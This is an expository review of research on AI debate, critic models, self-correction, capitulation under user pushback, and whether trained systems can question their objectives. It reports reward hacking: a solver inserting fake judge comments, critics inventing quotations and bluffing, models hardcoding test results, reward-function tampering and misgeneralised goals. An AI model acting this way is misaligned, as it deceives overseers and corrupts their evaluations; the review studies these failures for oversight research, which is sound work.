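Earlier studies of shared errors compared only answers that models gave separately. Elasky and colleagues show that one copy of a model can also find faults in a solution another copy has just written, often enough to help a weaker judge. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges did much less of their own checking once a critic had responded.

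Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to the judge. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a fresh examination of the solution seems to have helped more than the argument that followed.

It is less clear what distinguished the successful pairs. A later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), emphasises that the judge needs a minimum level of ability. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones, and five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the critic's advantage over the judge.

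Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

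The percentages for debate are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly at first and 53 at the end. That improvement is statistically significant, but with so few people, the final 57.6% isn't reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change could easily be due to chance.

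Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let groups of judges discuss their verdicts. When all the judges in a group were the same model, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern.

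### Training debaters to win

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win debates. A model that trains against a judge could learn to find real errors or learn which false objections the judge believes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that, on questions about passages, the judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher after a model had trained by debating itself, although the training never used the correct answers. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement.

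Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied training in more detail in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

The researchers trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic wrote a short critique of it. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. With six votes for the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's weights never changed, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

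Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge by inserting fake comments attributed to it. About 90% of the solver's solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even as its reward kept rising.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the solver did not develop the same tricks. Training on verified answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability may be more useful than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

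The critic had to keep learning, since critics with fixed weights were no better than no critic in preliminary experiments. Kenton and colleagues also matched solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training, to see whether they were improving or just cycling through the same strategies, as players can in rock-paper-scissors. Both improved at first and later levelled off, with no clear sign of cycles.

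### Better objections or more persuasive ones

The critic sometimes correctly identified steps that the solver had skipped or claims that it had not justified. Other objections were about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. Early in training, the critic often accepted a solution as correct, but later it rarely did. It became equally unlikely to accept solutions in some runs where its instructions told it to confirm correct ones.

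Instructions to the solver also had little lasting effect. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it eventually solved the problems anyway because that earned more reward. The reward determined what both roles learned, which improved the solver but made the critic worse.

With a weaker judge, the critic came to rely on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold type and capital letters. Even with the ordinary judge, a critic with no length limit soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words. They think that without a restriction like this, debaters will normally learn to exploit the judge.

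Another experiment shows that the critic's lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. When the researchers used the correct answers to reward it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Detecting errors was therefore a separate skill from convincing the judge, and an ordinary debate rewards the critic only for convincing the judge.

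A partly dishonest critic can still help to train the solver. Suppose it persuades the judge to reject 90% of wrong solutions and 60% of right ones. A right solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favors right solutions. This may be why, with a weaker judge, adding a critic and then a rebuttal by the solver improved accuracy, even though both sides had learned to bluff and exaggerate.

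Other researchers have had less success at preventing exploitation. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with false objections. They suspect the mathematics problems were too easy for the model, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning artificially. They also cite research that imitated debate training by generating many critiques and keeping the most convincing. Having a critic improved accuracy, but selecting for more convincing critiques added little.

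Rewarding a model for winning thus improves its objections only to the extent that the judge can tell good objections from bad ones. In mathematics, a judge can often check whether a step follows. On questions about values or badly documented history, the judge may have little to go on except how convincing each side sounds, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such questions.

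The judge in their experiment also had a similar design and training data to the debaters. A blind spot that the judge shares could therefore persist, as in safety training with an attacker and a defender, because the critic would get no reward for exposing it.

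## Models that criticise their own answers

In self-critique, the same model writes the answer and criticises it, whereas the critic in judged debate is at least a separate copy of the model with its own task. If limits shared by the answerer and the critic ever prevent a model from challenging itself, they should do so in self-critique.

### Why a second look could help, and why it could fail

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as with factorisation. A model reviewing a solution also has the whole solution to work from, whereas it had only the question when it began writing.

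In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a model was asked what remainder (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) leaves when divided by 7, if n leaves a remainder of 2. The model correctly reduced the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, then wrongly said that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. When asked to look for an error, it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, so it only had to divide 24 by 7, and it got the right answer, 3. The same weights produced both solutions, but the second calculation was easier.

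A model that reviews its own answer can repeat the mistake that produced it. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) describes a puzzle in which a small circle rolls once around the outside of a circle three times as wide. A model answered that the small circle turns three times, because the large circle's edge is three times as long. The small circle actually turns four times, because going around the large circle adds a turn. When the model reviewed its answer, it confirmed its formula and arithmetic, which were both right, but it missed the extra turn again and kept the answer.

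### When revision raises accuracy

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for when revision helps. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and k the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only if a is below c / (c + k). The table shows what happens to 100 answers if revision corrects 40% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones.

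| Right at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 5 | 65 |
| 70 | 12 | 7 | 75 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | 85 |

The review is equally good in every row, but it helps a weak model and harms a strong one because the strong model has more right answers to lose. If a model is right 95% of the time, a review that corrects 40% of the model's errors raises accuracy only if it makes fewer than about 2% of the right answers wrong.

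### Early results

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, review their answers and answer again, with no outside information. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's fell only from 75.9% to 74.7%, but on commonsense questions it dropped from 75.8% to 41.8%. The researchers concluded that the models could not tell whether their own reasoning was right. Asking for a review could also mislead the models, because it suggested that something was wrong and the other options often looked plausible.

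Earlier experiments had reported large gains from self-correction, but some of them used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the commonsense questions under these conditions. Each question has five options, though, and picking a new one at random after each wrong answer would bring the score to about 88% in two rounds, so the gain was very little evidence of self-criticism.

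Another reported gain, on a writing task, came about because the first prompt left out requirements that the request for revision included. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision and 75.1 with it.

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking* coined the term "Degeneration-of-Thought" for a different failure, in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas when it reflects. On 200 questions with tempting wrong answers, reflection raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to only 27.5%. A debate between two copies of the model, with a third as judge, reached 37.0%. The instructions told one debater that it disagreed with the other. The debate used more text than a single answer, but so does a vote among several answers, which reached only 29.5%. It seems the model could already produce some of the missing objections,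 but did so only when given a role that called for them.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find faults in ChatGPT's answers (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Both models started from the same checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights. Critiques are hard to judge when nobody knows what is wrong with the answer, so OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then rated new critiques, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

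CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers did, even though the programmers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. For errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it made this mistake less often than it did alone.

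People supplied the external signal, because whoever inserts a bug knows where it is. The evaluation used only bugs that people had inserted or noticed, so it could not measure errors that both people and models overlook.

### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar and colleagues tried to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers to competition mathematics problems by showing it examples of self-correction. Before this training, the model got 52.6% of the problems right on its first attempt and only 41.4% after revising. Revision fixed wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and made correct answers wrong on 15.8%.

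The researchers first collected the model's own successful corrections and trained it to imitate them. This made the model slightly worse at revising than it had been before training, and revision lowered its accuracy from 55.4% to 41.2%. Every training example showed a wrong answer turning into a right one, so the model had no examples of when to leave an answer alone. In another version, the researchers trained the model on wrong solutions paired with right ones, and revision then raised accuracy by 1.8 points. When they added pairs in which both solutions were right, the model's revisions no longer changed whether any answer was correct.

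Imitation fell short for two reasons. The first is distribution shift. The examples contained mistakes from an earlier version of the model, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. The model got better at correcting the mistakes in the examples and worse at correcting its new ones. The second is what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. A model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to correct itself or by giving its best first answer and not changing it. The latter is easier to learn, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's current answers led to it too.

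Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer and a penalty if its first answers move away from those of the original model. It therefore can't succeed just by improving the first answer. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the model also receives a bonus of

α × (reward for the second answer − reward for the first).

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With α = 2, the model's total reward over two attempts is 2 if both are right, 3 if it corrects a wrong answer, 0 if both are wrong and −1 if it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

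As written, this objective gives a higher reward for a wrong answer followed by a correction than for two correct answers, so a model could score higher by deliberately getting its first answer wrong. That doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where first-answer accuracy rose to 60.0%. Revision then raised accuracy to 64.4%, correcting 5.8% of the answers and making 1.4% wrong.

Under Lee's rule, the original model's revisions would have helped only if fewer than about 24% of its first answers had been right. SCoRe raised that threshold to about 86%, mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. In programming tests with a different Gemini model, SCoRe had more effect on correcting wrong answers. The share of problems that revision corrected rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share that it changed from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

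Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with extra attempts. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote among separate attempts improved accuracy by 7.4 points. The gain was 10.5 points when half of the solutions were first attempts and half were revisions of them, so revising helped more than making additional independent attempts.

As in the Manufactoria experiment, the model learned under fixed rules, but people had to find the right ones. In this case, they had to notice that the obvious objective rewarded superficial revision. An answer checker also supplied the rewards during training, although the model had no access to it when tested.

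### The "aha moment"

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before their final answer, seem to criticise themselves without being asked. They often write "wait" or "alternatively" and return to an earlier step. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this behaviour had emerged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek used the GRPO algorithm and rewarded correct answers and the required format. The responses got longer during training, and DeepSeek described the model's new ability to reconsider what it had written as an "aha moment".

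Other researchers soon questioned whether the ability was new. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) ran the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already produced words such as "aha" and "wait". Reinforcement learning made them more frequent, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found reflection at various points during pretraining. For instance, a model given its own faulty reasoning with "Wait," appended could go on to say it had made a mistake.

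Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced where the word "wait" comes from. They examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 models still used "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. Similar phrases, such as "hold on" or "let me check", did not take its place. But 13 of 14 models began to use "wait" after training on written-out reasoning from other models.

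OLMo-3's developers published its weights from every stage of training, so its use of "wait" can be traced through the process. At the end of the main stage of pretraining, the model hardly used the word. After a later stage that included examples of reasoning, it used it about 4 times per 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13.

This fits the testable version of confinement quite well, since reinforcement learning mostly amplified a habit the model had learned from its data. The one exception also fits, because its base model did write "wait", though only once in about 434,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning made the word more than 100 times as frequent, mostly at the start of real attempts at correction.

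But a habit learned by imitation may still work. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions and recorded whether OLMo-3, which had learned the habit this way, then wrote "wait" or a similar word. After reinforcement learning, its use of these words distinguished faulty steps from correct ones better, though it also wrote them more readily in general. The 17 models that hardly used such words still made large gains, so a model can become much more accurate without visibly criticising itself.

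### How often reflection changes an answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what reflection achieves in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion weights. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers used another model to find every possible final answer in each solution, and counted everything after the first one as reflection.

More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

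The 2% figure makes reflection look weaker than it is, because a reflection that follows a right answer has nothing to correct. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a first answer, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. Unless the detector sometimes stopped the model too early, continuing past the first answer removed about a sixth of the errors. Many corrections may also happen before the first answer. If a model corrects a dropped minus sign halfway through a calculation, this method counts the correction as part of the first try.

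Reinforcement learning mainly improved models' first answers. In two comparisons, it raised their accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but increased the gain from later reflection by at most 0.3 points.

In another study where imitation failed to teach correction, Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions to the same problems, varying the share that contained a successful correction from none to all. The share had no consistent effect on how often the models corrected a wrong answer. Solutions with more reflection of any kind did improve the models, but nearly all the improvement was in their first answers. The researchers suggest this is because long reflections show a model several ways to approach one problem.

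### Errors in a model's own text

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to recognise it, or may just not look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest case, the error is the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

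1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message).

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. A fall from 80% to 28%, for example, is a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could recognise many of the errors but left them uncorrected in their own text.

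Just adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of the errors without "Wait" and 87% with it, about as many as with the reasoning mode on. All the tests started from an error, so they didn't measure how often the added word might spoil a right answer.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several widely used sets of example conversations, at least half of the answers contain no word that marks a correction, because people who write example answers remove their mistakes. In one set of solutions by reasoning models, the median solution contains 170 such words. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76% on mathematics tests, although almost none of the examples were about mathematics. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small or negative, meaning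 that some were better at correcting errors in their own text than in text given to them.

This counts against one explanation of why models fail to criticise themselves. Many of the failures came from a habit the models had learned from their training data, and training on different data removed much of that habit.

The inserted errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes itself. Tsui therefore collected mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as if someone else had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could have caught at least that share in their own text, but the result also suggests that attributing the mistakes to someone else isn't enough for a model to catch most of its real ones.

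### Giving way under pressure

Lee's rule also applies when a user questions an answer, although the model may then change it just to agree with the user. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged the answers that two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights gave to trivia questions. The models replaced 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers with wrong ones but corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. At those rates, pushback lowers accuracy if more than about a quarter of the first answers are right. One model gave way more often to "Are you sure?" and the other to an emotional appeal. Neither objection contains evidence about the answer, so this looks like compliance.

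Lee found that the effect of asking a model to reconsider can depend on how much it is allowed to write before it answers again. He gave multiple-choice questions to four models with up to 8 billion weights and, after they answered, told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.4% of its right ones, which left its accuracy about the same or slightly lower. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and spoiled 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Always switching to another option at random would correct only a third of the wrong answers, so Qwen3-4B must have done some useful reasoning.

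That doesn't show that the challenge itself helped. Lee recorded the first answer before the model had written any reasoning, so the long reply was its first chance to work on the question. A test of the challenge's effect would also need a run in which the model writes 1,024 tokens without it.

Lee's other results help distinguish criticism from compliance. He trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-4B's internal activity to predict when the model would correct a wrong answer. When replies were short, the classifier could also predict when the model would abandon a right one. This suggests a general tendency to change answers, whether or not they are wrong. With long replies, the classifier no longer helped. In another test, without reasoning, Lee altered the model's internal activity until it never gave up a right answer. The model then almost stopped correcting wrong ones. Training a model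 only to stand firm may therefore also make it worse at admitting mistakes.

A model can concede a point without changing its answer. OLMo-2, one of Lee's models, began about 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but kept about 80% of its right answers. Models also sometimes abandon right answers they were confident in. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

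Larger models may do better. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared how 60 models respond when a user pressures them, and found that more capable models more often held their position and supported it with evidence (a correlation of 0.57). But holding a position only helps if the position is right, so a test of self-criticism also has to count the wrong answers a model defends.

### Help from a different model or a verifier

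A separate critic can take on a new role, make different errors or supply independent information about whether the answer is right. Tsui's experiment shows that the same model can sometimes take on the new role itself, if its own answer is presented to it as someone else's. Some of the benefit of adding a second model may therefore not depend on what that model knows.

A different model can also catch errors that the first one can't detect, but models share some mistakes, which limits how much this helps. Researchers could measure the remaining gain by giving the first model's uncorrected mistakes both to a different model of similar ability and back to the first model, then comparing how many each corrects.

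Unlike either kind of critic, a verifier can keep revision from lowering accuracy. If it never rejects a right answer, and the model revises only what it rejects, then k in Lee's rule is zero. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored 89.0% on school mathematics after two rounds of revision when it had to judge its own answers, and 97.5% when it revised only those that were actually wrong. But a verifier may show only that an answer is wrong, not how to fix it. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which even strong models failed to fix their programs after learning which tests the programs had failed.

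The model doesn't need the external signal when it reviews its work. SCoRe's model learned from a checker and then corrected itself without one. It is less clear how well such training carries over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. CriticGPT is somewhat encouraging. It learned mainly from bugs in code, but it also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless, and most of that data did not involve code.

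## Whether a system with a fixed objective can question that objective

People decide what makes an answer correct when they choose the training objective, even if the model corrects its own answers. The same is true in self-play and debate. According to the fixed standard premise, the system can't question their choice.

### Deutsch's argument

David Deutsch has defended this view in essays and interviews since 2012. Together they contain an argument with three steps:

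1. Thinking consists of conjecture and criticism.
2. Objectives are conjectures too, so a thinker must be able to criticise its own objectives and choose others.
3. A program that maximises a fixed objective cannot do this.

He concludes that training a program to meet an objective won't make it think.

The idea that thinking is conjecture and criticism comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In the essay that the Oxford Martin School published, Deutsch quotes Popper's claim that people learn by "trial and the elimination of error", not by copying. In "Beyond Reward and Punishment", Deutsch argues that even imitation works this way. An observer who watches a man cut a groove in a piece of wood and put kindling in it has to guess what he is trying to do. Adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses can help the observer choose among them, but Deutsch says it can't produce a new one.

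He treats goals the same way. A person looking for an explanation has no criterion of truth to aim at, so she can't fix the objective of her search in advance. She forms and improves her objectives during the search.

Deutsch uses chess programs to argue that a system with a fixed objective cannot question it. He says that every advance since Alan Turing's design of 1948 has come from confining the program more narrowly to moves that are likely to win. This makes the program good at chess but prevents it from considering any other reason to play. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview for the Dutch research organisation TNO, he says that AI "must be obedient" and is almost the opposite of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thinks that even an AI's moral behaviour comes from its programmer.

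Deutsch also doubts that developers could train a program to choose its own motives. He imagines a school with compulsory lessons in disobedience and a test. A pupil who studies hard and passes has obeyed the school. Rewarding a program for rejecting its objective seems to have the same problem.

The step from a fixed objective to obedience is the weakest part of the argument. A conventional chess program contains its goal, because its search compares positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, but a trained network may contain no such goal. Deutsch also accepts that an AGI could be a deterministic program, which would follow unchanging rules. Some fixed rules must therefore not prevent a system from questioning its goals, and he needs a reason to think that a training objective would.

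David Deutsch's answer to a test proposed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes this question harder. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates their conversation to 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solves quantum gravity and can explain how it did so and why it chose the problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said this would convince him, because human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

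That answer fits Deutsch's earlier remark that we would know an AGI when we saw one. But if developers had trained GPT-8 by gradient descent on fixed objectives, the method he rejects would have produced a thinker. The test also depends on whether the model's story is true, since a model could solve the problem because someone told it to and then make up a reason for choosing it.

### Whether a trained system pursues its training objective

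Training uses an objective to change a network's weights, but the trained network doesn't necessarily represent that objective or try to achieve it. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued this in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target".

Suppose someone trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as those that recognise rubbish and move the arm towards it. Turner argues that even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because training has strengthened computations about rubbish rather than reward. He calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

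Turner argues that selecting for reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent earns a reward for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training also favours agents that go to red things.

If this is right, the training objective is more like a rule for how the system learns than an order it must obey. It would then be the kind of fixed rule that Deutsch accepts. Training would produce the system's own goals, and whether the system could revise them would be a separate question.

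Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust an agent's choices directly from reward, without using a model of the world to plan ahead. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with him, arguing that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Turner has withdrawn part of his argument. He had argued that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward, so training can't strengthen them. But a language model has already read about reward during pretraining. In a later essay, he says reward optimisers are more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce one spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of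 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong desire for reward, but a model that wanted reward and had learned not to tamper with its reward function might behave the same way.

The same essay distinguishes reward optimisation from specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. A model that writes the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem is gaming the specification, but it may do this without having reward as its goal.

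### Agents that learned a different goal

Experiments have confirmed that a system can learn a goal that differs from its training objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

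This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but in training "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this ambiguity as two objectives having the same optimal policies in every training situation. No amount of training in those situations can distinguish them.

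Counting coins alone can hide the problem by suggesting partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may just reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of one system can learn different goals. Their agent had a critic, which estimated future reward, and an actor, which chose moves and learned from the critic's estimates. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had been. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went past those positions, through the wall, and kept going right in all 114 cases.

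These results are a problem for Deutsch's claim that AI does what its programmers tell it to do, because nobody told the CoinRun agent to go right. But the agent didn't choose that goal by criticising the coin as an objective, and there is no sign that it considered the matter. A system can therefore learn a goal that differs from its training objective without challenging that objective.

A learned goal can even be more rigid than the objective behind it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and lost points at every mistake, even though it could observe its past rewards and so had evidence that following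 was failing.

Another of their agents did change course, because its training never ended. It earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first it learned to chop as fast as possible and destroyed nearly all of them. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave enough standing for the others to grow back. Continued training on the same objective had corrected the strategy that the agent first learned from it.

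Language models can misgeneralise in similar ways. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten arithmetic examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before answering. When they asked it to add 6 and 2, with nothing unknown, it first asked what 6 was. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the right answer to every training question was option A. The trained models chose answers by position rather than content.

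An adversary can sometimes correct a learned goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to that corner gets 99% of the possible reward, so training that stops just short of perfection may never correct the mouse's goal.

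The remedy is to let an adversary choose the mazes. It looks for high regret, the difference between the best possible reward and what the mouse actually gets:

regret = reward of the best policy − reward of the current policy.

If each piece of cheese is worth 1, the mouse's average regret in the original mix is only 0.01. In a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is 1. The adversary therefore keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that nearly minimises the worst possible regret can't lose much reward by pursuing the wrong goal. In their experiments, training methods based on this idea were more robust than training on randomly chosen mazes, though they still sometimes failed.

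The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in unusual mazes and that the adversary can create them. Simple variety may also help. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their CoinRun agent by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In both cases, the system came to pursue a different goal because the old one scored poorly on a fixed objective. A fixed objective can therefore help a system challenge its *learned* goals. It doesn't help the system challenge the objective itself in the same way, because the adversary measures regret only against that objective.

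### Stating an objection to the objective

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can describe its training objective and argue against it. It can explain that next-word prediction rewards a common mistake over a rarely stated truth, and propose training on verified answers instead. Training on that same objective may have taught the model to write this criticism, but the criticism is still sound.

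Two tests help show whether the model has questioned the objective or only described a criticism that others have made. It should be able to apply the criticism to an unfamiliar objective, and it should drop the criticism when someone shows that it doesn't apply. A model could pass both tests with its weights frozen and its training objective unchanged.

A model can criticize its objective more easily than it can act on that criticism. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling* describes how reward can separate a model's written reasoning from the answer it selects. It also cites research on reasoning models that followed misleading hints. In 55.4% of those cases, only the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint, and in 0.5% only its answer did. A model's stated reasons may therefore be of little use in predicting what it will do.

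Statements about reward are particularly hard to interpret. TurnTrout gives the example of a model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward". The model may value reward for its own sake or want it for some further purpose. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating claims about AI from its training text. An essay in which a model argues against reward is similarly hard to interpret.

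A more informative test would check whether a model reports a flaw in its scoring rule instead of exploiting it. Experimenters would also need a version in which the rule only looks flawed, to rule out that the model rejects every rule without assessing it. Even if the model passed both versions, they would not know whether it had questioned its deepest standard or had judged the scoring rule by another standard it learned in training, such as being helpful.

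People seem to be in much the same position. Someone who doubts that her career is worthwhile usually judges it by something else she cares about, such as her family or the good she could do elsewhere. She may later doubt those values too, but she can't doubt all of them at once because she would have nothing left to judge by. If this counts as questioning a standard, it would be unfair to require a model to do it without relying on any standard.

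### The comparison with natural selection

People evolved under something like a fixed criterion, since genes that led to more surviving descendants became more common. Yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. Langosco and colleagues point out that people tend to care more about things like food and love. TurnTrout uses the same example to argue that selecting for a quantity needn't produce a creature that pursues it.

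But this comparison combines two different things. A person who eats too much sugar because sweet food was once scarce resembles the CoinRun agent. Her goal used to go with reproductive success and no longer does. Someone who decides not to have children after thinking about what makes a good life has considered a natural goal and rejected it for a reason. Only the second case is evidence against the fixed standard premise. Deutsch counts this ability among the brain's unique achievements. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he writes that the brain can understand that obeying its inborn instincts may be morally wrong.

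Deutsch's own account of human origins makes the comparison harder for him to defend. He argues that the ability to innovate can't have driven the evolution of the human brain, because hundreds of thousands of years passed with almost no innovation. Instead, he says, people benefited from copying the existing culture faithfully, which required them to guess what others were trying to do. On this account, a process that favoured conformity produced minds that could later reject what they had copied. Pretraining also rewards faithful imitation, so it might have a similar result.

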